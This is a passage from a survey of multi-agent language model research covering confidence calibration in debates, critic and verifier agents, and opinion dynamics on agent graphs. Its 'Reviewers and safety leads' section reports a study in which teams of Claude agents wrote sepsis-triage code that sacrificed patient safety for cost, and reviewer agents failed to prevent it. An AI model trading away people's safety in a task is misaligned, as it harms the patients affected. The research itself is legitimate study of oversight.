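| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 59.3% | 72.9% | 63.7% | 53.2% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 49.1% | 87.9% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 45.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, maths | 49.1% | 83.9% | 44.0% | 36.2% | 47.4% | 56.6% |

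Agents were overconfident in all four cases, and in three of them a random agent would have been a better choice than the most confident one. The comparison slightly favours the random choice because it considers only readable answers, while the most confident agent may have given an unreadable one. Jiang and colleagues also don't publish margins of error for the last three rows. Even with these limitations, it is hard to dismiss a deficit of 11.2 points for the most confident agent.

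The biology result for gpt-oss-120b shows how AUROC can mislead. Its AUROC was 63.7%, yet choosing answers by confidence did worse than choosing at random. The maths result shows why, since most of the apparent link between confidence and correctness came from agents being more confident on easy problems. Across all questions, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 72.1% of the time. Among agents answering the *same* question in the same turn, the figure was only 57.0%, and nearly a third of those comparisons were ties.

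Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right. Its AUROC was 80.6%, well above that of the stated confidence, but using it to choose among the agents' answers gave the right one in 49.9% of turns, almost the same as before. Its most useful input was the round number, which is the same for every agent in a turn and so can't by itself distinguish right answers from wrong ones within that turn.

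Choosing well between the agents' answers couldn't have gained much on the maths problems, because only 1,184 of 11,122 turns contained both a right and a wrong answer. The copies ran at a temperature of zero, which makes their answers less varied. The published counts imply that the most confident agent was right in about 60% of these mixed turns, a small but real advantage over the 52% for a random agent.

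Calibration was easy to repair. The researchers fitted a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on half the problems and applied it to the other half. For gpt-oss-120b on maths, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 27.8 points to 0.8. AUROC stayed at about 72%, because a curve that never slopes downward can merge scores but can't reverse their order. For Gemma on maths, the gap fell to 0.1 points, but the corrected scores were close to the average accuracy, 49%, for every answer, so they were no use for choosing an agent.

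A system could use the corrected scores to decide when to stop or ask for help, even if it couldn't use them to settle an argument. Before the correction, three-quarters of gpt-oss-120b's maths answers had a stated confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. After the correction, 14% of the answers met the same threshold, and 91% of those were right.

The audit also found that, at the same stated confidence, the odds that a maths answer was right fell by about 60% with each additional round. The problems that needed more rounds were probably harder, so this doesn't show that talking made calibration worse.

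### Private answers and public statements

In 20.4% of the maths turns with two readable answers, the chosen agent publicly gave a different answer from the one on its private form, so the confidence that got it chosen was in an answer the group never saw. The share is 26% to 27% if Gemma models judge whether the two answers are equivalent.

In one turn, the three agents privately answered 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78. The right answer was 27, and the tie rule happened to choose the agent that had given it. That agent then ended its public message with 24. It hadn't seen the second agent's 24, so it can't have been copying. The group recovered in the next round.

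Most of these switches were not conformity. Of the 1,927 changed answers, 62.4% matched no answer the agent could have read in the discussion, while 12.4% were classed as echoes of another agent's public answer. Of all the changes, 17.4% corrected an error and 25.7% introduced one, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 points over all the turns compared.

In the other three cases, the public answers were more accurate than the private ones, by 0.9 to 12.2 points, with the largest gain for Gemma on maths. Jiang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this is because the private form requires a structured answer, while the public message gives the agent room to work through the problem again. If they are right, the form records confidence before the agent has reworked the problem, and a system that weights public answers by confidence should ask for it again afterwards.

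### The same vote share, before and after talking

A group can also express confidence through its votes, by treating an answer with 80% of the votes as 80% likely to be right. After agents talk, the same vote share can correspond to a different chance of being right. Suppose three independent agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions. When an answer gets 100% of their votes, it is right 77% of the time. If two of them always copy the third, every answer they give gets 100% of the votes but is right only 60% of the time.

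CAGE-CAL, the method proposed in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* in May 2026, tries to correct for this by comparing a group that talked with the same group answering in silence. The agents combine four models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4) with five styles of prompt. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The agents answer independently, and the same agents answer again while communicating.
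2. The method builds a graph for each run. A link between two agents records whether they could communicate and how strongly their successes and failures matched on the 20 most similar training questions. Further groupings join agents that share a model, a prompt style or an answer.
3. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other to represent the effect of talking.
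4. From both lists and their difference, the network estimates the probability that the group's most popular answer is right. It learns this from questions with known answers.

The experiments confirm that talking makes agents' errors more correlated. For two agents that used different models and prompt styles and didn't communicate, the correlation in correctness was about 0.35. A round of debate added 0.12. Sharing a model added 0.10, but sharing a prompt style added only 0.01, so giving copies of one model different roles does little to make their errors independent. By the usual formula for effective voters, 15 agents with a correlation of 0.35 are equivalent to 2.5 independent voters, and a round of debate, which raises the correlation to 0.47, reduces that to 2.0.

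Vote share was sometimes a better guide to accuracy after agents had talked. Its average gap from accuracy was 18.0 points for silent groups and 14.6 after debate. Silent agents often scatter their wrong votes, so the winning answer is more likely to be right than its vote share suggests. Talking concentrates the votes, which raises that share. Vote share was too low for silent groups on GSM8K, but much too high on TruthfulQA when agents answered in a chain. A correction that lowered confidence after every discussion would increase the error wherever vote share was already too low.

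CAGE-CAL reduced the gap to 5.6 points, averaged over five benchmarks and five ways of connecting the agents, and raised AUROC to 83.6%, from 72.8% for vote share. Fitting a correction to vote share alone cut the gap nearly as far, to 7.0 points, but left AUROC at 72.6%. Asking a language model to judge the final answers didn't improve AUROC either, which was 70.6%, or 71.3% when the prompt described how the agents had communicated.

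Little of this benefit came from the comparison with the silent group. A version that used only the talking group's graph reached 81.3%. Adding the silent group's graph raised that to 81.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the benefit came from other information in the graph, such as which agents tend to fail together on similar questions.

Some of the improvement may come from recognising hard questions. The largest improvement, from 66.2% to 90.5%, was on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains 23 very different tasks. The network receives a summary of each answer's meaning and correlations from similar questions, which could help it identify the task and its usual difficulty. That would help in deciding whether to trust a group's answer, but not in choosing between two agents.

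### Combining two agents' confidence

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use a much simpler correction for shared evidence. Two agents answer, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Each agent's second answer replaces its first only if its confidence has risen by more than a learned threshold. The system then combines the two remaining confidences. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the odds they imply, with $o_1$ the larger. The odds that the chosen answer is right are

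$$o = (o_1 o_2)^w \text{ if the agents agree}, \qquad o = (o_1 / o_2)^w \text{ if they disagree}$$

If the agents disagree, the system picks the more confident agent's answer. With $w = 1$, the formula treats the agents as independent, so two agents that agree with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a combined confidence of 0.90. If they disagreed, the first agent's answer would get 0.63.

The researchers fitted $w$ on separate questions, using 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. $w$ was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. Using the median lowers the combined confidence in the example from 0.90 to 0.81 when the agents agree and from 0.63 to 0.59 when they disagree. At the median, the two agents together supplied about two-thirds of the evidence that two independent agents would have. They probably shared some errors before they talked, so $w$ doesn't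 measure the effect of discussion alone.

The fitted discount reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.0 to 5.5 points when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 11.2 to 6.3 points for stated confidence. It didn't change which answers the system chose and hardly changed their ranking.

The threshold and the combination of scores did improve the ranking. Elahi and colleagues measured accuracy as each system discarded its least confident answers, and their method beat a single agent, ordinary debate, and debate held only when the agents disagreed. Applying the same formula to the first answers alone did significantly worse, so the confidence scores after discussion seem to have added information. However, the experiment had no control in which an agent answered twice without discussion, which might also have added information.

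Better confidence didn't always come with better answers. On college-level MMLU questions, ordinary debate scored 4.4 points higher than a single agent on F1, a measure similar to accuracy, and the combined system scored 1.9 to 3.4 points higher. On the other four benchmarks, which include judging opinions and hate speech, ordinary debate scored 3.3 to 8.2 points lower than a single agent, while the combined system mostly scored within a point of it or higher.

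### Training a score that means something

Fan and colleagues go further and change how agents produce confidence. Their trained agents don't write down a number. After answering, an agent writes an analysis of how reliable its answer is, and the system then compares the scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ that the model gives to two marker tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

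Because $c$ varies smoothly with the model's internal scores, training can adjust it directly, which isn't possible with a number the model writes as text. On logic questions, the first agent's AUROC was 75.0% with this method and 50.1% with written numbers, which is no better than guessing. On maths questions, it was 89.5% with this method and 74.8% with written numbers.

The second agent reviews the first agent's answer and states its confidence in the final answer. That confidence had an AUROC of 78.7% on logic and 89.3% on maths, compared with 69.3% and 81.1% when the agents were trained only to answer correctly. Hiding the first agent's confidence raised the squared error of the second agent's confidence on maths from 0.082 to 0.165 but barely reduced accuracy. So a reviewer that can judge a solution well without the first agent's confidence may still need it to set its own accurately.

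The same experiments included the trained debate method of Zhu and colleagues, which had an AUROC of only 52.0% and 52.6% on these two tasks. The comparison is a little unfair because that method was designed for several agents debating, not for one reviewing another. But the result suggests that confidence learned in one kind of exchange may not carry over to another.

In Fan and colleagues' system, information flows only from the first agent to the second, so the two can't raise each other's confidence over several rounds. All the agents start from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters.

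Untrained token probabilities may be less reliable for critics than for the agents they criticise. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, had one GPT-4o mini agent argue for a range of scores for a student essay and another challenge its argument. GPT-5 mini then rated the reasoning of both. On average, token probabilities correlated with the rated quality of reasoning at 0.34 for the first agent and 0.18 for the critic. They also detected serious failures, such as invented evidence, better for the first agent (AUROC of 80.4%) than for the critic (63.4%).

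A critic can raise many different objections, so its words may be harder to predict even when its reasoning is sound. That would make low probability a poor sign of a bad objection. The figures may be somewhat high for both roles, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and report the strongest result for each. They also measured the quality of the reasoning as rated by another model, not whether the final score was right.

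### An experiment that would settle the question

*CRAwDAD* (2025) has two reasoning models debate questions about cause and effect, and compares confidence in right and wrong answers before and after one model challenges the other. A decisive experiment would also need a control group of agents that reconsider their answers alone, as in Hao and colleagues' study of answer changes, and would need to compare agents answering the same question.

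Once agents have talked, most of them agree, and the few remaining disagreements are unlikely to be typical. Comparing the confidence of right and wrong agents before and after discussion would therefore mean using different sets of questions for the two comparisons. To avoid this, the researchers could privately ask every agent for the probability of each answer that anyone had given at the start. An agent that had abandoned the right answer would still have to say how likely it was, so the same answers could be compared throughout.

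A test could have agents answer independently, then keep only the questions on which at least one is right and one is wrong. Starting from those answers, the agents in one copy of the group would each reconsider alone, while those in another would talk, using the same number of tokens. All the agents would then rate the original answers again. The main measure would be how often each group gives the right answer a higher average probability than the most popular wrong one, before and after reconsidering or talking. Distinguishing a rate of 60% from 55% would take about 1,500 disputed questions per condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same questions. In Hao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agents disagreed on about a fifth of MMLU-Pro questions, so 7,500 similar questions would be enough.

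If the rate rises more in the group that talks, systems should weight the final answers by confidence stated after the discussion. If it rises more in the group that reconsiders alone, they should collect confidence before the agents read one another's answers and use those scores in the final vote. The experiment would need groups made up of copies of one model as well as groups of different models, since the audit found that confidence can be mildly useful in one model and misleading in another.

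## What does a critic add?

If confidence doesn't reliably show which agents are right, a group can use a critic to judge the answers. Most critics are also language models, and many are copies of the model whose work they judge. A copy that shares the proposers' mistaken belief will approve their mistakes. A critic moves a group toward the truth only if it objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones, which requires information that the proposers lack or haven't used. That information can come from training with an answer key, from a different model, from a tool, or from an outside check such as running a program.

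### When an objection is worth acting on

In *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026), Fang, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge draft solutions to competition maths problems. They published its verdicts on 4,184 drafts by two small models.

| Draft | Critic objects | Critic accepts | Objection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 892 | 271 | 76.7% |
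| Right | 216 | 2,805 | 7.1% |

The critic objected to 1,108 drafts, of which 216 (19.5%) were right. If another model attempts those problems from scratch, accuracy rises as long as more than 19.5% of its answers are right. If the critic had picked 1,108 drafts at random, about 800 of them would have been right. The new answers would then have to be right more than 72.2% of the time, which is the accuracy of the drafts overall.

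Revisers usually start from the draft, so they may keep a right answer despite an objection. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right, and let $h$ and $f$ be the critic's objection rates for wrong and right drafts. After an objection, the reviser corrects a wrong draft with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $\ell$. Accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,h\,g - p\,f\,\ell$$

which is positive when

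$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\ell}{g}$$

Suppose the reviser corrects 20% of the wrong drafts it receives and spoils 10% of the right ones. With the critic in the table, it corrects 178 drafts and spoils 22, a net gain of 3.7 points. With a critic that objects to the same number of drafts at random, it corrects 62 and spoils 80.

As in the earlier calculation for PEAR, losses outnumber corrections once the proposers are accurate enough. With the objection rates in the table and the same reviser, this happens when draft accuracy exceeds about 95.5%.

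A valid objection also doesn't help if the reviser can't fix the fault. *LEDGE* (2026) separates the critic's failures from the reviser's in image generation, where a critic describes what is wrong with a picture and an editing model changes it. On pictures of objects that the critic hadn't seen in training, the success rate was 50.3% with an ordinary critic's instructions and 64.4% with instructions based on the known errors. Training the critic on such instructions raised the rate from 50.3% to 59.1%. Even with correct instructions, the editor failed on more than a third of the pictures.

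### Where the critic sits

Agents in PEAR both propose and criticise, whereas MacNet separates the roles and puts a critic on every link of the collaboration graph. Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built MacNet from GPT-3.5 agents arranged in graphs without loops. The critic on a link reads the work of the agent at one end and suggests changes, and the agent at the other end makes them. A fully connected graph of 64 proposers has 2,016 critics.

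The proposers carried out 93.1% of the critics' suggestions. At that rate, good and bad suggestions have nearly equal influence, so the outcome depends heavily on the critics' judgment. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with tests, MacNet solved between 37.2% and 55.5% of the tasks across its six graphs, while two of the four methods in the comparison solved 61.0% and 72.6%. On larger software projects, scored partly for completeness, MacNet beat all four methods with every graph. Critics that keep asking for additions should do well on that measure, and outputs became about 7.5 times longer as the network grew from one proposer to 16.

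Majority voting gained only 0.9% when Qian and colleagues gave it as many model calls as MacNet. But they didn't run MacNet without its critics, so their results don't show how much the critics contributed.

ACC-Collab pairs one critic with one proposer for five rounds, so the critic can directly help or mislead only that proposer.

Fang and colleagues use their critic as a controller that both judges drafts and chooses which model revises them. For each problem, it picks one of three models of increasing strength to write a draft. It then either accepts the draft or sends it with criticism to a stronger model, for up to three turns. Training rewards the controller for judging drafts correctly and for choosing a model that solves the problem, and penalises it for overusing the strongest model.

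This system, using models of 1.5, 7 and 30 billion parameters, averaged 80.5% on seven sets of maths problems. A trained router that chose one model per problem and never checked the answer averaged 69.1%, and the strongest model alone averaged 85.9%. Much of the system's gain over the router may come from sending failed problems to a stronger model. On AIME 2024, a hard maths contest, the system and the strongest model both scored 83.3%. The two smaller models solved only 10.0% and 6.7% on their own, so the strongest model almost certainly wrote most of the system's right answers. The experiments don't test whether the strongest model needed the written criticism or would have done as well with the problem alone.

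A critic can also judge a shared plan instead of individual agents' answers. In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2026), Qwen3-8B agents develop research proposals as a graph. Its nodes are claims, methods and evaluation plans, and its links show which ones support, contradict or depend on others. Each round, agents with different roles propose edits to the same version of the graph. A small trained network chooses one edit for each role, merges the edits, and decides whether the result is ready to write up.

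The finished proposals scored 7.41 out of 10 on average over two benchmarks, compared with 6.95 for the best existing method at a similar token budget. Experts who didn't know which system had written each proposal also preferred them. Research ideas have no answer key, so an error table isn't possible. The critic learned from labels that a heuristic program had assigned to 400 sets of examples, so it can pass on the designers' idea of a well-formed proposal, but its training included no evidence about which ideas would work.

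### What training adds

Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *ACC-Collab*, trained both the critic and the proposer. At various points in a discussion, they had each agent write an ordinary response, one steered toward the right answer, and one steered toward a wrong answer. They simulated another round after each response to measure its effect on accuracy, then trained the agents to prefer the more helpful responses. Before training, critics agreed with the proposer too readily to change its answer. Trained critics disagreed more often and gave more detailed reasons.

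To separate the two agents' contributions, the researchers also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner. The table shows the results averaged over five benchmarks.

| Arrangement | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four untrained agents debating | 75.1% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Trained critic, untrained proposer | 76.9% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Trained proposer, untrained critic | 78.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
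| Both trained | 79.1% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Pairing a trained critic with an untrained proposer worked better than untrained debate. Once the proposer had been trained, training the critic as well added about half a point for Llama, just over a point for Mistral and nothing for Gemma. The proposer could apparently learn on its own much of what the critic had learned. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so these gains may not carry over to new subjects.

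Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, report a larger gain from a similar pair of agents, a proposer and a critic. They first trained both on feedback and corrections written by a more capable model. They then sampled alternative answers and criticisms and trained the agents to prefer those that led to right answers. At test time, the proposer answers once and revises four times, with the critic responding before each revision, and a vote over all five answers determines the final one. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on MATH-500.

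| Arrangement | First answer | Vote over five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer and critic | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Trained proposer and critic | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| Trained proposer, five independent answers | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained critic that gives only a verdict | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| One trained model in both roles | 57.0% | 59.6% |
| Verdicts from the answer key | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Without training, criticism made the answers worse. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B pair did worse still on GSM8K, falling from 83.4% to 67.0%.

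With training, the vote over revisions was 5.0 points more accurate than the first answer, while voting over independent answers gained only 1.0 point. The difference of 4.0 points, or 20 problems, probably overstates what criticism and revision added. Yuan and Xie counted a vote as right only if at least three of the five answers were right, and they seem to have scored the independent answers this way too. If so, the rule put those answers at a disadvantage. Two right answers would win an ordinary vote against three different wrong ones, but not this vote, and independent answers are more likely than successive revisions to split this way. The revisions also needed four extra calls to the critic. On GSM8K, where the proposer was already right 87.8% of the time, the two votes were almost equal (89.1% and 88.9%).

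A bare verdict was nearly as useful as written criticism on MATH-500, and more useful on GSM8K. Replacing the trained critic with verdicts from the answer key raised the score by only 2.2 points on MATH-500. But it raised the score by 7.1 points, from 54.2% to 61.3%, on maths questions from MMLU-Pro, which were unlike the training problems. The critic was much better at judging the kinds of problem it had trained on.

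### Shared blind spots

A critic without special training depends on its model's existing knowledge. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as judges of one another's solutions. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The critic in the first table accepted 3,076 drafts, of which 2,805 (91.2%) were right, so its gain is 19.0 points.

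Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when it judged those of a different model family. Models accepted each other's mistakes more readily when their solutions were more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. This may be partly because they had already looked for errors. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, which would leave fewer mistakes to find on a second look. Judging helped more in maths and logic than on questions of fact, which is consistent with the case for critique.

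A model that accepts many of its own errors may simply be a lenient judge. *Verification Mirage* (2026) therefore compared how often each model accepted its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling the judge who had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own, even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) similarly found that some of the best critics of reasoning about sound recordings were noticeably worse at judging their own reasoning.

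Choosing a critic from another model family reduces the overlap in errors on average, but two particular models may still share many errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found lower average error correlations between families than within them, but the ranges overlapped substantially for models of similar size.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) most directly compares a second opinion from the same model with one from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Two reviews by fresh copies of Opus found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

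GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker reviewer, did not help. It found 20.0% to 23.9% of the errors per review, compared with 27.1% for a fresh copy of Opus.

Two features of the experiment bias the comparison, probably in opposite directions. The scoring program partly matched Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, so Opus may have received too little credit. The experiment may also understate the benefit of using a different model, because Opus planted the errors deliberately. A different model should help most with mistakes that Opus makes because it has learned something false.

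*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that using either several copies of one model or several different models improved the detection and criticism of factual errors in generated text. Extra reviews from the same model can therefore help too, perhaps because each copy misses some errors by chance.

### Reviewers and safety leads

Critics can also fail because nobody gives them the right thing to check. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), teams of nine agents, all copies of one Claude model, wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

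With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work. They tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap in this task or in a second one, which involved a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

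The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. Naming a lead without the specification was effective with three of the models in the sepsis task, but its effect was inconsistent in the recommender task.

The lead was a copy of the same model as the reviewers, so it had no different knowledge to contribute. It seems to have helped because it was responsible for the whole program and so made sure someone tested it. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26.4 percentage points when a lead was added. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had run the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the lead's effect fell to 6.4 points. The specification on its own added 15.2 points, almost none of which came from those three behaviours.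 It probably helped by making the coders more cautious.

This analysis can't prove that testing caused the improvement, and the same behaviours explained less of the gap in the recommender task. The safety score measures how agents chose between conflicting goals, so it isn't comparable to accuracy on questions with a right answer. Even so, the reviewers' failure is hard to attribute to a lack of ability, because a single copy of the same model usually did better.

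### A comparison that would settle it

None of these experiments gives every arrangement the same budget. A fair test would take two models, A and B, that solve about the same share of the questions, and have several copies of A write first answers. It would then spend the same number of additional tokens in one of five ways:

- A writes more independent answers, which join the vote.
- A's copies revise their answers alone.
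- A fresh copy of A criticises the answers before A revises them.
- B criticises the answers before A revises them.
- B writes its own answers, which join the vote.

Comparing the first two with the third would show whether criticism from the same model helps enough to justify using it. The fifth matters because B's knowledge can influence the group's answer through its votes alone. If B's criticism beats A's but does no better than B's votes, the benefit comes from adding a second model rather than from its criticism.

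The researchers would then swap the two models' roles. If each model critiques the other's answers better than its own, the benefit comes from the difference between the models. If B is the better critic of both models' answers, the benefit comes from B's skill at criticism, even though B solves no more problems than A. A test of trained critics would also have to give the proposers equivalent training, since doing so in ACC-Collab removed most of the trained critic's advantage.

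Researchers should record the objection rates for right and wrong answers in every condition, so that they can trace a failure to the critic or the reviser. If one condition is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, about 900 questions would be enough to detect a three-point difference in accuracy between them.

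## Does the shape of the graph change the outcome?

An agent can correct or mislead only the agents that read its output, so the collaboration graph, which determines who reads whom, could matter as much as the choice of agents. The theory of how links between people shape their opinions is much older than language models, and researchers disagree about whether it applies to them.

### Averaging on a graph

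Morris DeGroot published the simplest model in 1974. Every agent holds a number, such as its belief that a claim is true. Each round, it replaces that number with a weighted average of the numbers it can see, including its own. As Noorazar (2020) explains in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*, the update for the whole group is

$$x(t+1) = W\,x(t)$$

where $x(t)$ lists the beliefs in round $t$ and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The group ends in agreement if, after some number of rounds, at least one agent has influenced everyone. The agreed belief is a weighted mean of the starting beliefs, $\sum_i z_i\,x_i(0)$, whose weights satisfy

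$$z_j = \sum_i z_i\,W_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i z_i = 1$$

These weights depend on the graph and on how much agents trust their neighbours, but not on what anyone believes.

In a star of three agents, a hub is connected to two outer agents, or leaves. If each agent repeatedly averages its own belief equally with its neighbours', the hub gives a third of its weight to each of the three agents, and each leaf gives half to itself and half to the hub. The hub's starting belief then has a weight of 3/7 in the final consensus, and each leaf's has a weight of 2/7. If the hub starts with a belief of 0.2 and the leaves with 0.8, the group converges on about 0.54.

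| Round | Hub | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Limit | 0.543 | 0.543 |

The group settles at 0.54, below the plain mean of 0.6, because the hub's belief has more weight than a leaf's. On a complete graph, the same three agents would reach 0.6 in one round. On a one-way chain, everyone would end up with the first agent's belief, since that agent reads nobody.

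Extra weight for the hub can make the group more or less accurate. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, consider agents whose starting estimates are right on average, with independent errors of variance $\sigma_i^2$. The agreed estimate then has variance $\sum_i z_i^2\sigma_i^2$, where $z_i$ is agent $i$'s weight. In a star of seven equally accurate agents, the hub's weight is 7/19 and each leaf's is 2/19, so the group is only as accurate as a plain average of 4.9 agents. The star's estimate is more accurate than the plain average of all seven only if the hub's error variance is less than about half of a leaf's.

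Friedkin and Johnsen added stubbornness. In their model, agent $i$ keeps returning to its starting belief with weight $\theta_i$:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \theta_i\,x_i(0)$$

If every agent in the three-agent star has $\theta_i = 0.5$, the hub settles at 0.38 and the leaves at 0.66, so the group stabilizes without agreeing. If only the hub is stubborn and it never moves, the leaves end up at the hub's value of 0.2.

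In both models, every new belief is an average of earlier ones, so no agent can become more confident than the most confident agent was at the start, or less confident than the least confident one. Under Bayes' rule, beliefs can move outside that range. If three agents with independent evidence each move from 0.5 to 0.6, pooling that evidence should take them to 0.77. A group whose beliefs leave their starting range is therefore not averaging, though it may be reasoning well.

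### Do language models stay in the range?

Several studies find that language models roughly follow these rules. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeGroot averaging described DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly and Qwen2.5 agents nearly as well, but it fit Mistral Large agents poorly. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) concludes that simple linear rules of this kind are enough to describe deliberation. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's model to rounds 0 to 7 of deliberations that included an attacker, then used it to predict rounds 8 to 10. How well the model fit varied between model families. If beliefs have nearly settled by round 7, this is an easy test, because almost any rule would predict little further change.

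*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites these fits to small groups, but it also cites work by Yazici and colleagues, whose agents did not reach the consensus that DeGroot's model predicts.

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tested the range limit directly. Three copies of a model, connected in a one-way ring, diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy gave its five most likely diseases with probabilities, then revised them over five rounds, each time after reading its own last answer and its neighbour's. Across 30 runs per model, the probability of the right disease rose more than 0.10 above its starting range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

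With a margin of 0.02, all three models left the range in about three-quarters of runs, but chance could produce that. Each run has three starting probabilities and 15 later ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be one of the later 15 in 83% of runs. Llama's larger departures from the range are harder to explain by chance, although its probabilities also varied more than the other models' did.

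Pokharel and Dantu explain the escapes by giving each agent a hidden *anchor* $b_i$, a belief that pulls on it whatever its neighbours say:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \gamma \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \big(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\,\big(b_i - x_i(t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents that $i$ reads, $\gamma$ is the pull of the neighbours and $\beta_i$ is the pull of the anchor. If the anchor is the agent's own first belief, this works like Friedkin and Johnsen's model. If it lies elsewhere, the agent can move outside the range of the agents' first beliefs.

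The anchor model gives each agent an extra hidden quantity, which will always improve the fit to old data, so Pokharel and Dantu fitted the model to two runs of each case and used it to predict the third. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in how beliefs moved, compared with about 5% for the two classical models. For Qwen, it explained 8%, slightly less than the classical models. For gpt-oss, it predicted worse than assuming the average change. The classical models explained only about 13% of the variation for gpt-oss, although Pokharel and Dantu describe it as following the classical rules.

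They acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model and that they inferred the anchor instead of measuring it. They could have measured it directly by asking each agent to revise alone. Leaving the range also didn't make the groups more accurate. Llama's groups ended on the right disease in 43% of runs, and the other two models' groups in 57%.

The experiment used only one graph, but the anchor model also applies to others. If the agents are copies of one model and share an anchor of 0.9, they stay at 0.9 once they all believe it, because neither their neighbours nor their anchors pull them away. A star, a ring and a complete graph therefore all end at 0.9, and the shape of the graph affects only how the agents get there.

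### Measuring the update itself

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reports almost exactly this pattern. He tested eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on 45 claims: 15 true, 15 commonly believed but false, and 15 uncertain. The prompt showed the model a belief it had supposedly already stated, then a peer's estimate, and asked for its updated belief as a two-digit percentage. Dhayalkar read the new belief from the probabilities the model gave to each possible number, which avoids the randomness of sampling an answer.

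He then computed the weight that the agent had in effect given its peer:

$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the agent's old and new beliefs and $x_j$ is the peer's. If an agent at 50% hears 80% and moves to 65%, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 90%, $\lambda$ is 1.33. If it drops to 45%, $\lambda$ is −0.17, meaning that it has moved away from its peer. Depending on the model, 5% to 24% of updates had a negative weight, which no averaging rule allows.

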